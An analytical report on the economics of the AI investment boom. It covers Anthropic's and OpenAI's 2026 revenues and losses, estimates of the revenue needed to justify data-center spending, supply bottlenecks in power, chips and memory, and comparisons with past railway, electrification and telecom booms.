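Anthropic's figures are the most detailed because it had to publish its accounts before listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table adds figures from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Some entries for the first two quarters were calculated from totals for longer periods.

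| Anthropic in 2026 ($ billions) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| That spending as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percent, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Even so, revenue growing 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple in a year.

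Anthropic attributes its operating loss of $567 million mainly to short-term compute, on which it spent $5 billion in the quarter. It also booked about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. But Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of its revenue a year later.

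Anthropic's net loss was far larger than its operating loss. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the net loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the recorded value of Anthropic's convertible notes rose because the company became more valuable. The charge involved no cash, and according to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months.

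OpenAI is smaller and loses much more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that its quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. These losses exclude pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

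Annualized revenue claims deserve more caution than quarterly results. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The lower figure is consistent with OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which was growing fast and works out to $40 billion a year.

### Counting each dollar once

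Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the labs' revenue would count much of the money twice. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full amount as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as a selling expense. If the cut is $20 and Anthropic spends another $58 renting computers from Amazon, Amazon takes in $78. The two companies' revenues add up to $178, but the customer paid only $100.

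The safest way to measure revenue is to count only what final customers pay. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year, about five and a half times as much as a year earlier. Adding Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for Anthropic at the end of October to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $130 billion. Even this total combines figures that the two labs calculated differently.

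Cloud customers also pay for AI that doesn't come from either lab. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose by about $8 billion across all suppliers. So at least $5 billion of AWS's growth, or $20 billion at an annual rate, must have come from other customers. But some of those customers were buying ordinary storage, and one was OpenAI, which signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025.

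The $1 trillion example can be scaled to companies' actual spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion in 2022, by Wachter and Wachter's count. If everything they spent above that level in later years was for AI, their AI spending totaled $355 billion over 2024 and 2025, and spending in 2026 will raise the total to $935 billion.

| Period of spending | AI part ($ billions) | Yearly revenue needed, six-year chips ($ billions) | Yearly revenue needed, three-year chips ($ billions) |
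|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 355 | 146 | 217 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 935 | 383 | 571 |

It takes time to install new equipment and find customers for it, so revenue in late 2026 should be compared with spending through 2025. On that basis, the two labs' $130 billion covers about 90 percent of the revenue needed if chips last six years and 60 percent if they last three. For all spending through 2026, the figures are 34 and 23 percent. Much of the disagreement about a revenue gap comes from this choice of dates.

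By late 2027, then, customers would have to pay about $383 billion a year. The labs' combined revenue will reach about $250 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 if it keeps rising by the same number of dollars each quarter, or about $510 billion if it keeps rising by the same percentage. The requirement lies between the two, and sales of other AI products would help meet it. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the requirement for late 2028 rises to about $730 billion.

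The comparison overstates the revenue needed by including Meta, which uses most of its computers for its own products and earns the money back through advertising, which no count of AI revenue includes. Without Meta, the requirement for late 2027 falls to about $320 billion. But the table also leaves out spending by Oracle and the specialist cloud companies, which the labs also rent from, and this makes the requirement too low.

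### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. Sacra puts the amount due before 2031 at $447.5 billion, and nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments.

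These dates imply average payments of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic kept spending 58 percent of its revenue on compute, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current rate. Its revenue has grown much faster than that would require. It also had $147 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments twice. That doesn't include the $81.3 billion it raised by listing.

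Anthropic's spending is risky because it has to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. If some of these are start-ups spending their investors' money, part of Anthropic's revenue depends on private investment too. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, so enforcing those rules would reduce its revenue.

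Anthropic owes at least $276 billion of the commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Those companies count the money in their backlogs of signed orders, which they cite as proof of demand. But the value of Anthropic's orders depends on its future sales.

Labs need even more revenue to justify their valuations than to pay their suppliers. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 percent of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. If that share fell below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. Anthropic then sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its listing, so disappointing growth could lower its share price and make it harder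 for the labs to raise money long before Anthropic missed a payment.

### The case that revenue will fall short

The best-known early version of the argument came from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. In September 2023 he started with Nvidia's chip sales, then about $50 billion a year. He doubled that to include the rest of the data center, then doubled it again because the companies selling AI need a margin of about 50%. The chips therefore had to generate $200 billion in revenue. Cahn generously estimated the industry's revenue at $75 billion, which left a gap of $125 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with higher chip sales and found that the industry needed $600 billion and was $500 billion short.

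With Nvidia's latest data center revenue of $108 billion a quarter, Cahn's method gives a required revenue of about $1.7 trillion a year. The gap in dollars has grown, but revenue has grown faster in percentage terms than the requirement. Since mid-2024 the requirement has nearly tripled, while OpenAI's annualized revenue has risen from $3.4 billion to $50 billion. The method also compares one year's chip purchases with one year's revenue, although the chips earn money for several years, so the gap looks largest when spending is growing fastest.

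Bain estimated in its 2025 technology report that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short, even with generous assumptions. It assumed that capital expenditure would reach $500 billion a year and that cloud companies can sustainably spend a quarter of their revenue on it. That is a stricter standard than a 10 percent return. By the method used here, six years of spending at that rate would need about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue, which is what Bain expected the industry to earn.

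The two labs' revenue would have to almost double every year from its October level to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2030. It grew far faster than that over the past year, but few businesses of this size have sustained such a pace. Bain thought spending of $500 billion a year would be hard to support in 2030, and the four largest spenders alone will already spend about $730 billion in 2026.

Storm uses figures from Bain and one from the bank JPMorgan, which estimated that a 10 percent return on investment through 2030 would require revenue of $650 billion a year. JPMorgan's estimate looks too low. It is 13 percent of $5 trillion, the low end of the range that the bank expected companies to spend. That revenue could yield a 10 percent return only if the equipment lasted about 15 years and cost nothing to run.

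Storm argues that the cost of running AI models rises faster than revenue. The price of processing a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. But models that reason at length use many more tokens, about 22,000 for a typical business query in 2025, compared with fewer than 220 in 2021. By these figures, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents, while the answers got much better.

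The extra tokens in a long chain of reasoning also bring in revenue when customers pay by usage. Such customers supplied 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Storm's claim has failed for Anthropic, whose compute costs fell from twice its revenue to about half of it. The claim holds up better for OpenAI, whose losses are still growing. Most of its users pay nothing, and each of their queries costs the company money.

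Some of Storm's evidence is weaker than it appears. He estimates that OpenAI has about 4 million paying subscribers, which he calls 5 percent of its 800 million users, but 5 percent of 800 million is 40 million. He also subtracts OpenAI's revenue over seven quarters from its $12.4 billion of computing costs and concludes that it lost around $5.6 billion on its models. The revenue figure was a minimum, so the loss on that measure could have been smaller.

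Storm's paper appeared in December 2025, a year in which OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion. OpenAI now earns $10 billion in a quarter, and Anthropic earns more. These figures refute the idea that AI would have too few paying customers to produce revenue on this scale, but Storm's conclusion may still be right because companies have also raised their spending.

### Cheaper models and customers' returns

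Falling prices could still offset the growth. When a lab halves its price, usage has to double before revenue recovers. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the company estimates that the increase would have been about $600 million larger without price cuts and discounts. OpenAI cut prices aggressively and its revenue still rose by nearly half, so its customers' usage must have grown much faster than its prices fell.

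Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, limit what AI labs can charge for ordinary work. Storm expects cheap Chinese models to start a price war that American labs cannot win. Some customers have already switched part of their work. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and American companies now host Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Yet many customers still pay for the strongest models. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

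A price war would hurt the labs more than the owners of data centers, because open models need chips too. If competition cut the seller's share of revenue in the example from 40 to 10 percent, customers would need to pay $273 billion a year, instead of $410 billion, to support $1 trillion of spending. The labs would then have little left for research or their investors, and private investment could fall while the data centers stayed full.

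Prices matter less if customers earn a good return on what they buy. Early evidence suggested that returns were poor. Storm cites a report from MIT's NANDA project, which found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots did not raise revenue growth. He also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024. The workers saved about 3 percent of their time with chatbots, and the economists could rule out effects larger than 1 percent on earnings or hours. In US Census surveys, AI use among companies with more than 250 employees was falling in the autumn of 2025.

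These studies are about older products. The Danish surveys ended before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. A worker's earnings can also stay flat while the employer benefits. Newer evidence is mostly about customer spending. According to Sacra, Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the year.

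Companies probably wouldn't keep buying on that scale if the product were useless. But managers can also spend out of fear that competitors will get ahead, and they may cut the budget after a year or two if they can't find the savings. The best-known successes are reported by companies that benefit from the publicity. PwC, for example, says it shortened an insurance process from ten weeks to ten days, and it sells such projects to clients. Independent studies of agents in ordinary companies would be better evidence of the product's value than another quarter of fast revenue growth.

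### What the spending implies about managers' expectations

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, start from what companies spend on AI and work out how much managers must expect AI's productivity to rise.

1. The Wachters assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return and no more. In their model, output is *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3), where *K* is capital and *z* is productivity. The best amount of capital is then proportional to productivity, so managers who think that productivity has risen by a factor *x* want *x* times as much capital.
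2. In 2022 the four largest spenders and Oracle together invested $155 billion. If assets last four years and companies were only replacing what wore out, their capital was worth four times that, or $620 billion.
3. From 2024 to 2027 the five will invest $2,452 billion, including the Wachters' own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. That money has to replace a quarter of the old capital, raise the total to *x* times its former level, and then replace a quarter of the larger total in each of three more years. In multiples of the old capital, 2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 0.75*x*.
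4. The solution is *x* = 2.69, so managers must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise to about 2.7 times its former level.

The Wachters assume a required return of 15 percent, but this does not affect the result because it is the same before and after the rise. The result does depend on asset life, with the same equation giving a factor of 2.3 for six years and 3.0 for three. If spending in 2027 only matched the Wachters' figure for 2026, the factor would be 2.4.

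A gain of 2.7 times in one sector would add about 5 percent to economic output by 2030. The Wachters also allow for two further jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance, which would raise the gain in output to about 20 percent with one jump and 58 percent with both. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percent in ten years, which, if correct, would mean companies are badly overspending.

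The model cannot show which view is right, because it assumes that companies are not wasting their money. It measures the gain that managers expect, and the Wachters give two reasons why the real gain could be smaller. Managers could all be too optimistic and discover that customers won't pay for more AI. Or each company could be building for a market that only one of them can win, so that together they build too much even if AI works as well as they hope.

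To allow for the second possibility, the Wachters repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it will be the only survivor. Amazon's spending implies a productivity factor of 2.0, Meta's 2.5, Alphabet's 3.1, Microsoft's 3.6 and Oracle's 6.1, so Oracle has the most to lose if demand falls short. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than the expected gain justifies.

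In the model, the AI sector's yearly output grows from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.3 trillion at the end of 2027. The sector includes everything the five companies' capital produced in 2022, even Amazon's deliveries, so the two labs' revenue is only a loose check on this growth. Still, their annual revenue rose by about $90 billion in the year to September 2026, far less than the expected increase of about $1.5 trillion in the sector's yearly output.

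## Whether power, chips and construction can keep up

Investment adds computing capacity only when a building, a power connection, processors, memory and skilled workers are all available at one site. None of these can replace another, so the scarcest one limits how fast capacity can grow. If chip makers deliver processors for 30 gigawatts (GW) of data centers in a year and power companies connect only 20 GW, a third of the chips will sit idle. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Late deliveries already kept Microsoft's spending below plan in the third quarter of 2026.

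But a shortage is more likely to limit how much companies can buy than how much they spend. Companies that compete for a scarce part bid up its price, so their spending can keep rising while capacity grows slowly. The table shows the state of supply for each input and the date when any shortage is expected to ease, if there is one.

| Input | Supply in 2026 | When more should arrive |
|---|---|---|
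| Grid connections | New lines and substations take about four to six years | 2030 to 2032, for work started now |
| Gas turbines | Orders rose 70% in 2025 | 15–27 GW at data centers by 2030 |
| Transformers | Tighter than a year earlier | – |
| AI chips | Growing fast, but more slowly than demand | Rising every quarter |
| Chip packaging | Short | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | Short | Not before the end of 2027 |
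| Construction | Two or three years per data center | Late 2028 to 2029, for sites started now |

### Grid connections, power equipment and builders

Grid connections take the longest. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a news summary of the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that a data center takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. A developer who starts on both today could have a finished building in 2029 but no line to it until 2031.

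More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks grid companies could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term by getting more out of existing lines and offering flexible connections, for instance to customers who agree to use less power when the grid is strained. Part of the limit therefore comes from rules, which governments can change faster than companies can build new lines.

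Some American developers avoid the queue by building their own gas power plants. A standalone plant needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a special report from earlier in 2026, puts the extra capacity at 30 to 70 percent, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that this route is faster for large projects. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

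Nuclear power will not help before 2030. By the end of 2025, data center companies had agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but IEA (2026) expects the first of them to start running only around 2030.

All of these routes need transformers, which change voltage. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of transformers, turbines and advanced chips tightened over the previous year. The IEA estimates that the power AI servers draw in a given space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Equipment designs are changing as a result, so factories have to retool while they expand.

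Skilled labor is harder to measure. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so a shortage that appears in 2026 could last into the next decade. Builders can hire electricians away from other sites by paying more, but this speeds up one data center by delaying another project. A labor shortage therefore seems more likely to raise costs than to put a fixed limit on construction.

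### Chips, packaging and memory

In an AI chip, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging is the factory step that joins the two on a shared base. A chip maker with plenty of processors still can't ship finished chips if it lacks memory or packaging.

The Decoder reported in 2024 that Epoch AI saw packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on chip output. Both were still in short supply in November 2026, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable). The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

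Chip output has nonetheless kept growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Chips are scarce because demand has grown even faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

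Server makers' order backlogs give a rough idea of how long buyers wait. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers, took $60.9 billion of new orders and ended with a backlog of $95 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*. At that quarter's pace, Dell would need almost a year and a half, until about the end of 2027, to fill the backlog. Its deliveries are growing, so the actual wait should be shorter.

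### The International Energy Agency's projection

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The special report a few months earlier had projected 950. The newer projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already announced. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies growth of about 16 percent a year, close to the 17 percent of 2025.

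Much of the increase will come from a small number of very large sites. The IEA counts 93 AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 GW, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity of all kinds by 2030, and AI servers will use more than three-quarters of it, according to O'Sullivan.

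In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would draw more power than those markets now use at peak times, according to Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet. Asianet Newsable names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. Developers will not build all of these projects. Some projects have no customer yet, and many developers initially request a larger connection than they need, so announced capacity is a poor measure of future demand.

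The IEA's dollar figures seem inconsistent with the current boom. Jiemian News reports that the IEA expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centers by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. If that total covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, investment would grow by an average of only 12 percent a year. In a special report, however, the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital expenditure by 75 percent in 2026. If all data center investment rose that fast, it would reach about $990 billion in 2026. The remaining $3 trillion would then cover only about $750 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, about a quarter less than in 2026.

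The electricity projection deserves more trust than the dollar total because electricity use in 2025 grew in line with the IEA's earlier projection, whereas the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity changes quickly. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center, including its computers, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, three-quarters of the 120 GW would cost $3.6 trillion to $4.5 trillion, excluding ordinary data centers and replacements for worn-out chips. Spending could therefore exceed $4 trillion even if data centers use no more electricity than the IEA expects.

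The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, down from 50 percent in 2025. The IEA says bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but that it is possible after 2030, once new factories and power lines are ready.

Even if electricity supply grows more slowly, compute can grow faster than it does, because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt. An owner can replace old chips with new ones in the same building and get more compute from the same power connection.

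### Whether growth is feasible until 2030

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), current trends are consistent with continued improvement in AI until 2030. The report also describes it as plausible that progress will slow or stop because of bottlenecks in data or energy, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

The detailed case for feasibility is in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. The compute used for the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) at their peaks. Epoch AI examined four things that could stop it:

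- electric power;
- chip manufacturing;
- the supply of training data;
- the "latency wall", a limit on speed that comes from unavoidable delays inside the computation.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Epoch AI asked what was technically possible, which leaves open whether anyone would pay for it. It assumed that chip makers would expand packaging and memory production. The result also depends heavily on how well a lab can train one model at several sites at once. Epoch AI found that a training run could draw 1 to 5 GW at a single location and 2 to 45 GW if spread over many, as The Decoder reports.

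Epoch AI later reached the same conclusion but put more weight on money and power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power, and considered power a more likely obstacle than chips or capital. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

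Some of this has gone better than a cautious reader would have expected. The size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, not far below the fourfold pace. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* started from an estimate of 5 GW for all AI data centers in the United States. The 93 sites in the IEA's count will have ten times that, although they are spread around the world and average only about half a gigawatt each.

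The cost per gigawatt has risen. Epoch AI's estimate of $200 billion for a 9 GW supercomputer works out to $22 billion per gigawatt, about half of what the IEA now reports. At the IEA's figures, the same supercomputer would cost $360 billion to $450 billion. The two estimates may not cover the same items, but a difference this large probably also reflects higher prices and denser equipment.

The supply of compute is also growing more slowly than the trend Epoch AI tested. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year and the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, or about 6.6 over four years. A run that took 5 percent of the world's compute in 2026 would take a third of it in 2030. That is possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. But the labs would have to outbid other buyers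 and divert chips from serving their own customers, who want more tokens than the labs can supply.

The feasibility analyses still support growth until 2030, but nothing in them suggests that a fourfold yearly increase could apply to the whole industry.

### Splitting spending growth into price and volume

A forecaster who sees spending rise has to work out how much more equipment the money bought. If spending grows by a fraction *s*, prices by *p* and volume by *v*, then

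1 + *s* = (1 + *p*) × (1 + *v*).

If spending on data centers rises 60 percent while component prices rise 25 percent, real capacity rises 28 percent (1.60 / 1.25 = 1.28). Subtracting 25 from 60 gives 35 percent, which is too high because the extra equipment also costs more. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices account for 47 percent of the rise in spending.

In the example, everything became 25 percent more expensive. If only chips and other equipment did, and they made up 70 percent of the original budget, the average price would rise 17.5 percent and capacity would grow 36 percent.

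Actual figures show a similar pattern. The table uses data from the market research firms IDC and TrendForce, as EconoTimes reports them. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027.

| Servers | Growth in revenue | Growth in units | Growth in revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, second quarter of 2026 against a year earlier (IDC) | 52% | 15.4% | 32% |
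| AI servers, 2027 against 2026 (TrendForce forecast) | 92% | 36% | 41% |

TrendForce attributes the higher average prices to shortages, above all of memory, and to more expensive complete systems. Only the price increases caused by shortages are inflation in the ordinary sense. When a system costs more because it does more work, the higher price pays for extra capacity. Suppliers also differ in how much of their revenue growth comes from higher prices rather than more units. Dell's AI server revenue, for example, doubled in a year mainly because the company sold more units.

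Counting servers understates the growth of compute because chips are becoming more powerful. Broadcom's chip shipments rose about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 21 percent more powerful. TrendForce's forecast implies that the average AI server will cost about 41 percent more in 2027 than in 2026. The price of compute would stay the same if that server also did 41 percent more work. If it did 50 percent more, total capacity would double and compute would become about 6 percent cheaper.

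Across the industry, compute seems to be getting cheaper despite the shortage. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies in the United States and China to spend 106 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. If that money buys 150 percent more computing power, in line with Epoch AI's trend, each unit will cost about 18 percent less. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different buyers and much of the spending goes into buildings for future chips.

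### How a shortage raises spending and then cuts it

Suppose companies decide in year 2 that they need 160 units of new computing capacity every year from then on, up from 100, and that suppliers need a year to expand.

| Year | Units wanted | Units delivered | Price per unit ($ billions) | Spending ($ billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 1.40 | 168 | +68% |
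| 3 | 160, plus 40 from year 2 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 | +49% |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 1.00 | 160 | −36% |

Demand is flat from year 2 on, but spending rises quickly for two years and then falls by more than a third. In year 2, higher prices account for all of the increase above 20 percent. In year 3, suppliers also make a one-time delivery of the units that buyers couldn't get before. By year 4, the backlog is gone and the price is back to its starting level.

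Early payments make spending peak sooner. TrendForce reports that some suppliers now ask buyers to pay in advance to secure supply. If buyers in the example paid a fifth of the year 3 bill a year early, spending would rise 118 percent in year 2, fall 8 percent in year 3 and fall another 20 percent in year 4. Spending would flatten in the same year that deliveries grew fastest.

Duplicate orders make the fall worse. A buyer who fears a long wait may order the same servers from two suppliers and cancel with whichever is slower. The suppliers then expand to meet orders that were never going to turn into sales. Dell's new orders were 3.7 times its sales in the quarter to July 2026. Either real demand in a shortage or duplicate orders could produce that ratio. Cancellations, or a backlog that shrinks while new orders fall, would help tell them apart.

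Spending doesn't have to fall when supply catches up. If the price of compute drops 20 percent and customers buy over 25 percent more, spending rises. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens is outrunning supply, which makes such a response more likely, at least at first.

The shortages probably won't end at the same time. Memory could become plentiful in 2028, while many of the power lines that developers are ordering now will not be ready until after 2030. Chip prices would then fall, but buyers would not have the power to run much more equipment, so the lower prices would do little to keep their spending up.

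## What past investment booms suggest

Spending on railways, power grids and telephone networks also rose fast for years and then fell steeply. Past cases like these can provide a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable cases. The table compares AI with four booms that commentators often liken it to.

| Boom | Peak share of national output | Takeoff to peak | Size of the fall | What remained |
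|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7–10% | 3 years (1844–1847) | 77% in miles opened per year, 1848–1851 | A network three times as long |
| American railroads, 1870s | Between 2% and 6% | 7 years (1865–1872) | 79% in new track per year, 1872–1875 | A network twice as long |
| American electrification, 1920s | 4%, unverified | Most of the decade | More than half by 1933 | Power in about two-thirds of homes |
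| American telecommunications, 1996–2002 | 1.0–1.2% | 4 years (1996–2000) | About half by 2003 | Fiber-optic lines, 97% of them idle in 2002 |
| AI in the United States | About 2% in 2026 | 3 or 4 years so far | – | – |

The figures for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s are the most reliable. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, puts Britain's yearly output at £460 million to £600 million. The Property Chronicle gives railway investment of £44 million for 1847, or 7 to 10 percent of output. A history blog, richardjohnbr (2008), gives a lower figure, about 4.5 percent of national income. Building then fell sharply. Companies opened 1,182 miles of railway in 1848 but only 269 in 1851, based on the yearly miles in service listed in Odlyzko (2012), *The Railway Mania*.

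The figures for American investment as a share of output are much less well supported. Tunguz (2025), an investor's blog post, gives 6 percent for the railroads of the late 1800s, while other estimates put the 1860s at about 2 percent. Some people quote 20 percent, but when a forum user, tripletao, looked for the source of that number, he or she instead found an economics paper with an average of 2.93 percent for the 1850s. The 4 percent for electrification comes from AIgazine, a website that cites no source for it, so a forecast shouldn't rest on it. The share for telecommunications is easier to estimate because companies' capital spending is known. It rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, when it was about 1.2 percent of output.

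### Getting a base rate from a few cases

All four booms ended in a steep fall, but that doesn't help a forecaster predict when a boom will end. Any boom in building something ends eventually, so a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that it ends in a given year.

Aldasoro and colleagues list six completed booms that allow a rough estimate of how soon AI investment might peak: mining in Australia, oil in Canada, commercial property in Japan, two American oil booms and American technology in the 1990s. Each lasted between 6 and 11 years. Together they lasted 46 years, so booms ended at a rate of 6 in 46, or 13 percent a year. But the AI boom has lasted about three years, and none of the six ended that early. Excluding the first three years of each boom leaves 28 years, which raises the rate to 6 in 28, or 21 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of AI investment peaking within two years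 is 38 percent.

This number is sensitive to when AI's boom is assumed to have started. If the start is 2020, the first six years of each past boom have to be left out. Only five booms lasted longer than that, and they ran for a combined ten more years, which gives 50 percent a year.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people remember the booms that ruined investors. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements compared AI with the canal and railway manias and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in a reversal of investment. We can't tell how often booms end well from a list of ones that ended badly. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a boom that ended well. British investors put about £70 million into railways in the 1830s. Share prices soon collapsed, but the finished lines went on to pay more than government bonds.

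That case shows that investors in a mania can make money, but railway building still fell after its peak in 1839 and 1840. It therefore changes the base rate for investors losing money, but not the one for investment falling after a boom. Anyone using past booms has to decide which of these outcomes to count before choosing the cases.

### AI's share of American output

The 2 percent figure for AI comes from TS Lombard, an economic research firm. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the firm expects the United States to account for more than 80 percent of $800 billion in worldwide spending on AI and data centers in 2026. The U.S. share would be more than $640 billion, in an economy of about $32 trillion.

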